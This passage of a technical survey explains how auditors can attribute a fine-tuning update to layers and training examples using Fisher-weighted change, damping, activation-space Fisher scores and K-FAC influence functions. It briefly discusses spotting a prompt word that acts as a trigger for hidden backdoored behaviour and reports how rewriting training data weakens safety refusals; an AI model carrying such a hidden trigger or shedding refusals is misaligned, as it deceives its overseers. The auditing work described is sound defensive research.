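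Rescaling is the simplest case. When a layer's weights are multiplied by ten, as in the earlier example, F_ii falls by the same factor as Δθ_i² rises, so the score F_ii·Δθ_i² stays the same. Rescaling can change a ranking based on EWC importance alone or on movement alone.

Rotations are more troublesome. An attention head, which lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text, multiplies the activations x at each position by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. The dot product of W_Q x_m and W_K x_n determines how much position m draws on position n. If we apply the same rotation to the outputs of both matrices, every dot product stays the same and so does the model's function, but the score of every individual weight in these matrices can change.

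For example, let two query weights have F = diag(4, 1) and an update of (0.1, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees mixes them:

| | Original weights | Rotated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Update | (0.1, 0) | (0.071, 0.071) |
| Diagonal entries of F | 4, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Off-diagonal entry of F | 0 | 1.5 |
| Diagonal estimates, ½F_ii·Δθ_i² | 0.02 and 0 nats | 0.00625 and 0.00625 nats |
| Full Fisher-weighted change | 0.02 nats | 0.02 nats |

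In the original version, the first weight accounts for the whole change. In the rotated version, the two weights have equal scores, which add up to less than the total because of the off-diagonal entry. Both versions produce identical outputs, so no experiment on their outputs could show which ranking is correct.

Which transformations of the queries and keys leave a head's function unchanged depends on how the head encodes word order. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that without rotary position encoding, a matching transformation of the keys can cancel any invertible transformation of the queries. Rotary encoding, which most current language models use, rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on position, so only rotations and scalings within each pair leave the function unchanged. For a head with 128 coordinates, this cuts the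 number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. The 45-degree rotation in the example would still leave the function unchanged if its two coordinates formed a pair. Some models also normalise the queries and keys, and *WUSH-KV* (2026) shows that in general this leaves only sign flips, which do not affect any score.

Rotary encoding does not restrict the value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on. Tran and colleagues show that any invertible transformation can still be inserted between them without changing the head's output. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), query heads that share values must also share this transformation. LoRA's two thin matrices have the same kind of freedom, since their product BA equals (BM)(M⁻¹A) for any invertible M. An auditor should therefore multiply B and A to get ΔW before scoring anything.

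Individual neurons are better defined in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so in general one can reorder the neurons, and sometimes rescale them, without changing the layer's output, but one cannot mix them. It can therefore be meaningful to say that fine-tuning changed a particular neuron. For an attention layer, it is safer to name a head, a matrix or a direction.

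K-FAC finds the same directions after the coordinates are rotated, but not after every rescaling. Suppose the gradient covariance of two coordinates is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], whose eigenvectors lie along the diagonals. If we multiply the first coordinate by ten and compensate elsewhere, the matrix becomes [[0.01, 0.05], [0.05, 1]], and its eigenvectors lie within about three degrees of the axes. The layer's total K-FAC score stays the same, but it is divided among different directions.

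Both models must also use the same coordinates. *GaugeQuant* rotates the matrices in attention heads to make models easier to compress. If someone applied it only to the fine-tuned model, subtracting the base weights would give a large update even in heads that fine-tuning didn't change. The Fisher-weighted change would not reliably correct this. A tiny rotation scores almost zero because it moves the weights in a direction that leaves the outputs unchanged, but when a rotation is large, the straight line between the original and rotated weights can pass through models that behave differently. An auditor could first align the attention heads using an algorithm from Tran and colleagues.

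### Damping

Computing the natural gradient requires inverting F, but for a large model F usually has no inverse. Martens notes that its rank is at most the number of reference examples times the rank of the Fisher matrix for the output distribution. With 1,000 token positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the rank is at most about 100 million. A model with a billion weights would therefore have at least 900 million independent directions with zero sensitivity. Some of these directions are symmetries like the rotations above, while others may affect only inputs missing from the sample.

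The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple α of the identity matrix I and inverts F + αI instead. Damping also limits the enormous steps that the natural gradient can produce in directions with tiny but nonzero sensitivities. But heavy damping wipes out the directions with small eigenvalues and turns the step towards the ordinary gradient, as *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) explains. In the two-weight example, the ratio of the first weight's movement to the second's is 0.5 without damping, 0.8 with α = 1 and 1.94 with α = 100, compared with 2 for the ordinary gradient.

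Damping also makes the step depend on the coordinates. With α = 1, the step in the example is proportional to (0.4, 0.5). If we multiply the first weight's value by ten, F becomes diag(0.04, 1) and g becomes (0.2, 1). Adding the identity matrix again and converting the result back to the original units gives a step proportional to (0.019, 0.5), so the first weight hardly moves. To get the original step, we have to transform the damping matrix as well, from diag(1, 1) to diag(0.01, 1).

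Picozzi demonstrated the problem in Pythia-410M by rewriting the activations for 12 prompts in increasingly stretched coordinate systems and recomputing the damped natural gradient. When Picozzi transformed the damping matrix too, the direction matched the original to within one part in a trillion. With a fresh identity matrix instead, the median error was 1.23 times the length of the original step, and the smallest was 0.54.

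Transforming the matrix only preserves the original, arbitrary choice. Damping with the diagonal of F instead, as the 2018 paper did, would remove the dependence on rescaling but not on rotation. A Fisher matrix computed on a broad collection of text would transform correctly under both rescaling and rotation, although it may also have directions of zero sensitivity.

Adding a penalty can also make a direction look important when moving along it changes no output. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, show that penalising large weights does this to symmetry directions by adding curvature to the training loss along them. Damping has the same effect in the audit formula, so part of the measured excess may be movement that did not affect the model. The auditor should therefore separate the damping term from ½ΔθᵀFΔθ and check several values of α.

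Martens shows that the natural gradient can be defined without damping if an auditor computes the gradient and the Fisher matrix F on the same data. The definition replaces the ordinary inverse of F with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts F only in directions where its eigenvalues are nonzero. The selected step still depends on the model's coordinates, but for a log-probability objective, the smallest step size, measured by F, that produces a given first-order change in the objective does not. Tiny nonzero eigenvalues can still make the calculation unstable.

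### Adam leaves an excess of its own

Fine-tuning normally uses Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Martens classes Adam as a method based on the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Unlike the natural gradient, Adam ignores interactions between weights, such as those in the earlier example of correlated weights. It also divides by a square root, whereas the natural gradient would divide by the Fisher value itself.

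In the two-weight example, if the averages of the squared gradients are 4 and 1, Adam moves both weights by the same amount. A gain of 0.1 then requires a KL divergence of 0.0028 nats, slightly more than the minimum. Adam's update also depends on how the weights are scaled. If we multiply one weight by ten, Adam still moves it by the same amount, so its relative change is a tenth as large. Two copies of a base model that behave identically but scale their weights differently can therefore behave differently after fine-tuning on the same data.

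Picozzi compared LoRA fine-tuning with natural gradients and with Adam. For the same gain on the training task, Adam changed Pythia-410M's predictions on unrelated prompts 60 to 250 times as much as natural gradients did. Excess change may therefore come from the optimiser, even if fine-tuning had only one purpose.

A second experiment used a smaller model, Pythia-70M, and a stronger baseline, a tuned version of AdamW (Adam with weight decay) with an explicit penalty on KL divergence. Both methods trained rank-4 LoRA updates to three target gains with eight random seeds. Picozzi then measured the KL divergence on 16 held-out prompts and computed the area under the curve across the three targets. The area was 1.57 times as large for AdamW, with a 95% interval of 1.14 to 1.98. Picozzi also measured how well the training transferred to other tasks and preserved the model's abilities, but found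 no support for a broader advantage.

The experiments differ in model size, LoRA rank and baseline, so they don't show how much of the smaller gap is due to the KL penalty. But they suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can change many predictions unnecessarily. To decide whether excess change is suspicious, an auditor would need to know how much a similar run with known, harmless data produces. Neither experiment examined where in the model the unnecessary change occurred.

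### Moving from weights to activations

The Fisher matrix can also measure sensitivity to a model's activations. Let h be the activations at one layer and position, and h_L the final activations from which the model computes its logits, using an output matrix U. For output probabilities p, the Fisher matrix of the final activations is

H = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

If J is the matrix of derivatives of h_L with respect to h, the corresponding matrix at the earlier layer is G = JᵀHJ. A small change δh causes a KL divergence of about ½δhᵀGδh. G has only one row and one column for each entry of h, so it has 16.8 million entries in a model with 4,096 activations per position. Researchers can compute its effects exactly, without K-FAC.

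Picozzi tested the formula by slightly changing the activations in 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion weights, across 99 combinations of model, layer depth and prompt. Picozzi computed each prediction before making the change and did not rescale the predictions to fit the results. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. These predictions were far more accurate than K-FAC's for the nine finished updates in the forgetting experiment, but Picozzi deliberately kept the changes small.

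Picozzi also tested larger changes to Pythia-410M's activations by switching off features found by a sparse autoencoder, which expresses activations as a combination of a few learned components. Over 303 such interventions, the Fisher estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for how strongly the feature was active.

Picozzi then divided each intervention's squared effect on an objective by its Fisher cost. For a given prompt and objective, this ratio is proportional to the necessary share of an update's Fisher cost, so the experiment is indirect evidence that such a share is informative. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the fraction of the probability change that fell on the chosen tokens, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching, which multiplies a feature's change by the gradient of the objective. But attribution patching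 was much better at predicting the size of the effect on the objective (0.987 against 0.525). An auditor would therefore want to use attribution patching to find what changed a behaviour, and the ratio to find changes that had little effect on anything else.

To compare two models, an auditor could run both on the same text, subtract their activations at each layer, and score the differences with G. The scores would show the prompts and positions where the differences affect the output most. The method also works if someone has rewritten the weights inside the attention heads, because this doesn't change the activations that pass between layers.

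The weakness of this approach is that a difference in activations does not identify the weights that caused it. Suppose fine-tuning changed only layer 3 of a 32-layer model. The altered activations would pass through the later layers, and the score at each of those layers would approximate the same final change in the output. The first nonzero score would still identify layer 3 as the source. But if fine-tuning changed every layer, the difference at each layer would combine the effects of all the layers before it, and G computed on the base model would not account for changes in the layers after it.

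The auditor can recover some of this information by changing one weight matrix at a time. If a matrix receives activations a, its update shifts its output by ΔWa, and the auditor can treat that shift as δh and score it. Averaged over the reference data, the score equals the exact Fisher-weighted change for that matrix, apart from interactions between positions. The individual scores show which prompts the change affects. A large entry in ΔW contributes nothing on a prompt where the activation it multiplies is zero. This calculation follows from the formulas, but Picozzi did not test it on fine-tuning updates.

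Scores for single tokens can also underestimate the change in a whole response. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that a Fisher estimate of divergence computed token by token leaves out how changing one token affects the divergence at later positions. This omission should matter little for tiny changes, but a larger change might alter the first word of a reply and so determine whether the model refuses.

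The same method can trace sensitivity back to the prompt. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) carry the Fisher matrix back to the numerical representations of the input tokens and use its most sensitive direction to rank the tokens by influence. Their two scores for the whole output distribution, one based on the Fisher matrix, significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Comparing the rankings before and after fine-tuning could reveal a word that has gained unusual influence, such as a trigger for hidden behaviour, if that word is in the prompt.

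## Can K-FAC influence functions trace a behaviour to parts of the model?

An influence function estimates how a model's weights and outputs would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Like the natural gradient, it multiplies a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix, but it uses the gradient from a single training example. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how one observation affects a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. K-FAC and its corrected version, EK-FAC, later made it practical for language models. Because these approximations treat each weight matrix separately, they let an auditor divide an influence estimate among the model's layers.

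### From a training example to a behaviour

Let J(θ) be the average training loss over N examples, and let r be the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to one of them. If we give this example a small extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) − ε log p(example). At the new minimum the slope is zero, so ∇J = εr. At the old minimum ∇J was zero, and moving the weights by a small amount δ changes ∇J by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of J. Therefore Hδ = εr, and

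δ = εH⁻¹r

Setting ε = 1/N predicts the effect of adding a second copy of the example, and setting ε = −1/N predicts the effect of removing it. Now let g be the gradient of a measured behaviour, such as the average log-probability of refusing a set of harmful requests. The behaviour changes by about gᵀδ, so its change per unit of extra weight, the influence score, is

gᵀH⁻¹r

A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would make refusals more likely. The Hessian of a neural network can have zero or negative eigenvalues, so researchers usually replace it with the damped Fisher matrix, F + λI. The predicted displacement is then a damped natural-gradient step on one training example.

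In the earlier two-weight model, F = diag(4, 1) and g = (2, 1). If a training example has r = (4, −2), then F⁻¹r = (1, −2) without damping. With 1,000 training examples, adding a second copy of this one would move the weights by 0.001 and −0.002. The influence score is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the copy would move both weights but have no net effect on refusals.

K-FAC influence functions normally rank training examples, not weights. An auditor with the fine-tuning data could compute (F + λI)⁻¹g once, take its dot product with the gradient of every example, and read the highest-ranked examples. This might reveal that a few hundred medical dialogues taught the model to refuse, but not which weights those dialogues changed, because the dot product adds up the effects of all the weights.

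### Dividing the score among layers

Treating each weight matrix separately makes the curvature matrix block-diagonal, so its inverse consists of the inverses of its blocks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use this to write the score as a sum over layers:

gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹r = Σ g_ℓᵀ(F_ℓ + λI)⁻¹r_ℓ

Here g_ℓ, r_ℓ and F_ℓ are the parts of the two gradients and the Fisher matrix that belong to layer ℓ. Each term is that layer's share of the influence. Unlike a Fisher-weighted score, a share can be negative, so shares can cancel. If the two weights in the example belonged to different layers, the layers' shares would be +2 and −2. An auditor who looked only at the total would conclude that the training example was irrelevant to refusals, although it has strong, opposite effects on them through the two layers.

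A layer's share has a simple meaning. If every other layer were frozen, the inverse would involve only F_ℓ, so the share predicts the effect of giving the example more weight while training that layer alone. The effect of training all the layers together can be divided quite differently. Suppose two layers have one weight each, with

F = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

and both g and r equal (1, 0.5). The table compares the block-diagonal calculation, which ignores the entry 0.8, with the full one.

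| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the interaction | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Including the interaction | 1.67 | −0.42 | 1.25 |

The entry 0.8 means that raising both weights would greatly change the outputs on the reference data. The full solution therefore raises the first weight further and lowers the second, even though lowering the second makes refusals slightly less likely. The two calculations give the same total but opposite signs for layer 2's share.

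The interaction can also create influence that a block-diagonal calculation misses. If refusals depended only on layer 1 and the training example had a gradient only in layer 2, each block-diagonal share would be zero. The full score would be −2.22, because changing layer 2 would cause a compensating change in layer 1. It isn't obvious which layer this influence should be attributed to, since the behaviour changes through layer 1 but the training example's gradient is in layer 2.

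Layer shares also don't explain the fine-tuning update. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, and so do their influence scores, both in total and within each layer. This is because giving every example the same extra weight would not move the minimum. The scores describe how the fine-tuned model would respond to a change in its training data, not how fine-tuning changed the base model.

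An auditor who has both models already knows the displacement and can use the path integral described earlier to compute each layer's contribution to the actual change. Influence functions are worth the extra work when the auditor also wants to know which training examples affect the behaviour through a given layer.

### Influence across layers in pretrained models

Grosse and colleagues applied this method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Before their work, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million. They measured a behaviour as the log-probability of a completion given a prompt, and searched at least 10 million pretraining sequences for those that would raise it most. They computed influence only for the feed-forward weights and treated the attention weights as fixed.

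On average, influence was spread almost evenly over the depth of the 52-billion-weight model. This average covers 50 queries and the 500 most influential sequences for each. Individual queries had more distinctive profiles:

| Kind of query | Layers with most influence |
|---|---|
| Famous quotations and simple facts | Upper |
| Mathematics, programming and translation | Middle |
| Role-play as an AI system | Middle, with some in lower and upper |

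The 810-million-weight model showed roughly similar patterns, but less consistently.

Restricting the calculation to one third of the layers changed which texts ranked as most influential. One query paired the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". For the upper and lower thirds, the most influential text contained that phrase. For the middle third, it was a passage on consumer confidence, the trade deficit and other economic indicators that did not mention the index. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the middle layers generalise more abstractly, and warn that using only the last layer, a common shortcut, would miss this.

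Similar queries had similar profiles, which suggests that layer shares carry some information. But Grosse and colleagues selected the sequences by their total scores, so a sequence with large shares that cancelled out would not have been among the top 500. They also did not check the shares by training or altering individual layers. They studied pretrained models, so their results concern how a model learned to produce a response, not why fine-tuning made that response more likely.

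The shares also depend on damping. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue. This damping divides the contribution of a direction with a hundredth of the average eigenvalue by 11, so a layer whose influence comes mostly from low-curvature directions can lose much of its share.

### Do influence estimates match retraining?

One way to test an influence score is to remove the training example, retrain the model and measure the difference. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for image classifiers of various sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended strongly on the test image and on the weight decay (a penalty on large weights)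 used in training.

Later researchers argued that much of the fault lay with the test. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the experiments and, according to Hong and colleagues, traced part of the fragility to the design of the evaluation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining on the same data produces a different model each time, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Hong and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that randomness explains a large part of the mismatch.

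The effect of one example is easily lost in this noise. Suppose removing an example changes the log-probability of a refusal by 0.001, while changing the random seed typically changes that log-probability by 0.1. Averaging n runs reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so even after 10,000 runs the noise in the average would be as large as the effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting how removing an example would change the whole distribution of retrained models. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, so a score for the average effect would have ranked that point too low.

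Noise is not the only problem. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining usually starts from new random weights, whereas the estimate describes a small move from the existing ones.
- Damping penalises moves away from the existing weights.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer.
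- The estimate assumes that the weights respond linearly.
- Software solves the equation for the displacement only approximately.

Bae and colleagues found that the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in every task they tried, including language modelling. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They therefore conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate, but estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

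They call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the current weights would change if we minimised the sum of three terms:

(average change in outputs) + ε × (loss on the example) + (λ/2) × (squared distance moved)

The Bregman divergence measures the change in outputs. For a language model with a softmax output, it is exactly the KL divergence from the current model's predictions to the new ones. For a small move δ, we can replace it by ½δᵀFδ. The sum is then ½δᵀFδ − εrᵀδ + (λ/2)δᵀδ, apart from a constant, and its minimum is at

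δ = ε(F + λI)⁻¹r

The derivation of the damped influence estimate doesn't require the model to have converged. The estimate predicts what would happen if someone adjusted the trained model to fit one example slightly better while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible.

Researchers still use this interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to address the original formulation's poor performance. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) applies it to groups of examples and judges estimates against the exact, nonlinear response.

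The PBRF is easier to match than a full training run because it stays close to the current weights. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as those of a much slower iterative method, and better than a plain dot product of the two gradients. However, they expect the PBRF to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of a new circuit. This could matter in an audit, because Chen and colleagues' circuit-discovery study found that circuits changed substantially during fine-tuning.

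### The linear datamodelling score

To reduce the noise, researchers now usually test predictions for large groups of examples. They draw perhaps 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data, retrain the model on each subset with several random seeds, and average the measured behaviour over the seeds. To predict the result for a subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results, usually averaged over many test inputs. It is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

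An LDS compares only rankings, so it does not measure whether the predicted changes have the right size. It also removes half of the data, which is a much larger change than the slight reweighting of one example that the derivation assumes. A high score is therefore good evidence that the estimates are useful for predicting the effects of retraining, even where their assumptions fail.

Hong and colleagues used the LDS to test how much each approximation to the curvature affects the accuracy of attribution. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For every setting, they retrained 5,000 networks, using 50 seeds for each of 100 subsets of the training data. The Hessian gave the most accurate predictions, closely followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix, then the block-diagonal Gauss–Newton matrix, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order. Better approximations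 of the Hessian led to better attribution, which had not been certain beforehand.

They also split the total accuracy lost in going from the Hessian to K-FAC into four steps. The table shows each step's share of that loss in an eight-layer network after different amounts of training (an epoch is one pass through the data).

| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
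| Use the Gauss–Newton matrix | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Drop interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Use K-FAC's directions, with corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Use K-FAC's own eigenvalues | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The −2% means that this step slightly improved the score.

Dropping the interactions between layers makes layer shares possible. At 1,000 epochs, this step caused 47% of the loss of accuracy, more than any other step, but only 8% of the error in the curvature matrix. The total loss of accuracy was fairly small, since the methods' scores were close together by then. Hong and colleagues measured the matrix error by applying the approximate inverse and then the true Hessian to a gradient, and checking how far the result was from the original gradient. The interactions also grew much stronger in deeper networks, so dropping them may be a bigger problem in language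 models, which often have dozens of layers. However, the networks here had only ten possible outputs, and the theory mentioned earlier predicts weaker interactions when there are many outputs.

K-FAC's eigenvalues accounted for 60% of the error in the curvature matrix at 10 epochs, 58% at 100 and 41% at 1,000. They caused between 18% and 46% of the loss in attribution accuracy (LDS) across all the training lengths, depths and widths in Hong and colleagues' tables, although Hong and colleagues attribute most of the loss to them in their summary. EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues, which helps, but the errors from the two earlier steps in the approximation remain.

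### Improving the estimate with ASTRA

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) introduced ASTRA, which reduces these remaining errors. ASTRA starts with EK-FAC's estimate v of (G + λI)⁻¹g, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. At each step, it computes (G + λI)v on a fresh batch of data, without constructing the matrix, and uses EK-FAC's inverse to correct v based on the difference between the result and g. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, whereas the same kind of iteration without EK-FAC can take thousands.

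ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings. These included image classifiers, regression networks and GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Testing on GPT-2 alone required fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the influence estimates from several separately trained models often raised its score to 0.6. The gain was especially large for ResNet-9, an image classifier, where the averaged estimates scored 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. An auditor usually has only one fine-tuned model to examine, so the scores without averaging are more relevant.

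The improvement makes influence harder to divide among layers. ASTRA uses the whole Gauss–Newton matrix, including the interactions between layers, so the displacement it predicts for one layer depends on the gradients in all the others. An auditor can still multiply each layer's displacement by its gradient and add up the results, but, as in the two-layer example, there is more than one way to assign the credit. Comparing these contributions with EK-FAC's shares would at least show whether the interactions matter for a particular model. An auditor should not rely on a layer's share if its sign differs between the two methods.

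Low-curvature directions were essential for good influence estimates. On two small-image datasets, Wang and colleagues used EK-FAC to restrict the estimate to directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably.

The Fisher-weighted change multiplies the squared movement along each direction by the model's sensitivity to that direction, while the influence score divides the product of two gradients by the same sensitivity. For outputs drawn from the model, the average squared gradient along a direction equals its sensitivity, so the division gives all directions roughly equal weight. A direction near the bottom of an auditor's Fisher-weighted ranking may therefore still contribute a lot to the influence score, and the two methods can locate a behaviour in different places without either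 being wrong.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extended influence functions to models trained in two stages. They ask how an example from pretraining affects what the model does after fine-tuning. Their derivation treats fine-tuning as minimising a loss L_ft plus a penalty (α/2)‖θ − θ_base‖² for moving away from the base weights. If extra weight on a pretraining example shifts the base weights by δ, the fine-tuned weights shift by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹δ, where H_ft is the Hessian of L_ft. Combining this with the earlier formula for δ, and dropping the constant α, gives the score

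gᵀ(H_ft + αI)⁻¹H_base⁻¹r

Here g comes from the fine-tuned model, while r and H_base, the Hessian of the pretraining loss, come from the base model. Bao and colleagues approximate both matrices with EK-FAC. They checked the assumption that fine-tuning stays near the base weights in two pairs of models, and in both the norm of the update was at most 8% of the norm of the base weights.

The two-stage score was tested on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights, where the task was to find the sentences that stated a fact among many that did not. With little damping, it found them better than an ordinary influence score computed only on the fine-tuned model. With more damping, both scores did little better than a dot product of gradients. Even the best results were far from perfect. In a separate case study, another model wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China, but the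 Wikipedia article ranked most influential said that they were not a Chinese tradition. A text can evidently score as influential because it shares a topic with the answer, even if it doesn't support the answer.

If both matrices are block-diagonal, this score also divides into layer shares. Bao and colleagues compared feed-forward and attention weights in a model with about 1.6 million weights, but did not report shares for each layer. They state that attention held 25% of the weights but contributed only 14.5% of the total influence. The 14.5% seems to be the relative drop in EK-FAC's rank correlation with a more exact calculation, which fell from 0.612 to 0.523 when they left out the attention weights. This shows that the feed-forward weights alone gave a similar ranking of training examples, but it doesn't measure how much influence passed through attention.

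For an audit of fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data matter more than the pretraining data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing influential fine-tuning examples changes the behaviour. They studied abstention, a model's willingness to decline a question that has no reliable answer, in four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They ranked the examples by their EK-FAC influence on abstaining responses to 300 questions. They then changed 2.5% of the data, taken from the top or bottom of the ranking, and repeated the fine-tuning from the same base model.

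Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either. But when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the responses as abstentions, the model abstained more, and when they rewrote them as answers, it abstained less. Both effects were much larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

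They repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests; higher scores are safer. The model scored 0.841 with the data unchanged. "Top" examples are predicted to promote refusals, and "bottom" examples to discourage them.

| Change to the examples | Top | Bottom | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
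| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite them to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite them to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the top examples slightly lowered the score, when it should have raised it, and doubling the weight of the bottom examples raised it. These differences are small enough to be noise. Rewriting responses to comply had a large effect even for random examples, and a larger one for the top examples. This advantage was not consistent, though. On another set of harmful prompts, the same rewriting gave scores of 0.334 for the top examples and 0.346 for random ones.

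The weak effects of reweighting do not necessarily contradict the LDS results. An LDS of 0.5 comes from removing half of the data and averaging over many seeds, whereas Luo and colleagues changed only 2.5% of the data. They also measured how often the model abstained, while the influence scores predicted the log-probability of particular responses. Still, reweighting is the change that an influence score describes, so its weak effect is a reason for caution. The rewriting results suggest that the ranking finds examples relevant to a behaviour, but they do not show that it correctly predicts the effect of each example as originally written.

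### How to test a layer share

The LDS and the experiments with rewritten responses use only the total score of each training example, so they don't test layer shares. A method could have a perfect LDS and still assign influence to the wrong layers. In the two-layer example, both calculations give a total of 1.25 and so would lead to the same prediction about retraining, but only one of them has layer 2 promoting refusals.

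An auditor could test the shares, since each one predicts what would happen if only that layer could change. Starting from the fine-tuned model, the auditor would give a group of examples more weight, train one layer under the PBRF's penalties with the others frozen, and measure the change in the log-probability of refusing. Repeating this for many random groups would give a rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes for each layer, much like an LDS. Training all the layers together and comparing the result with the sum of the separate effects would show how much interactions between layers matter. None of the studies described here ran this test.

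Even accurate shares would show only which layers would respond if the auditor slightly changed the training data now. The original fine-tuning run may have produced the behaviour mainly through other layers. To find out, the auditor would need to add each layer's part of the update to the base model and measure the behaviour again.

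## Does Fisher-weighted change predict how much behaviour changes?

Each layer's part of an update needs its own experiment to test. If Fisher scores reliably tracked changes in behaviour, an auditor could use them to decide which layers to test first. The simplest check is to fine-tune a model in many ways, compute one score for each whole update, and see whether higher scores go with larger changes in behaviour.

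The Fisher-weighted change approximates KL divergence, so it helps to know how well the exact divergence predicts changes in behaviour. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed answers. In a small experiment with images, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence from the base model, whichever method was used. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, although the researchers measured the divergence on the new task, not the old ones.

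*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship in language models. Across its models, methods and datasets, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with the loss of other skills, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation. Sometimes the model with the larger divergence forgot less. The study estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. Still, an auditor can't assume that even a perfect estimate would predict how much a model has forgotten.

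### Sensitivity along the update in the MixSD study

*MIXSD* (2026) tested a Fisher score directly. The paper introduces MixSD, a method for teaching a language model new facts with less damage to its other abilities. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses answers the model didn't write, which often contain words the base model assigns very low probability. In MixSD, the base model generates the training answers itself, producing some tokens with the correct answer in its context and others without it, so the answers stay closer to its usual style.

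The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on fictional facts, invented arithmetic operations and trivia questions. They compared MixSD with ordinary fine-tuning and with on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that is given the correct answers. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

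Their score is a ratio:

R = (ΔθᵀFΔθ / ‖Δθ‖²) / (tr(F) / n)

The numerator is the model's average sensitivity along the update. The denominator is the mean of the Fisher matrix's n diagonal entries, one for each weight, which equals the expected sensitivity along a random direction. A ratio of 2 means the model is twice as sensitive along the update as it is, on average, along a random direction.

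In the earlier example, weight A had a Fisher value of 0.01 and moved by 0.5, while weight B had a Fisher value of 4 and moved by 0.05. The sensitivity along this update is 0.0125 / 0.2525 ≈ 0.05, and the average over the two weights is about 2, so R ≈ 0.025. Doubling both movements would quadruple the Fisher-weighted change but leave R the same. The Fisher-weighted change therefore reflects both the direction and size of an update, while R reflects only its direction.

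The table gives the correlations with forgetting across all the checkpoints (models saved during or after training).

| Model size | Checkpoints | Ratio R | Squared size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 42 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4B | 45 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 8B | 40 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

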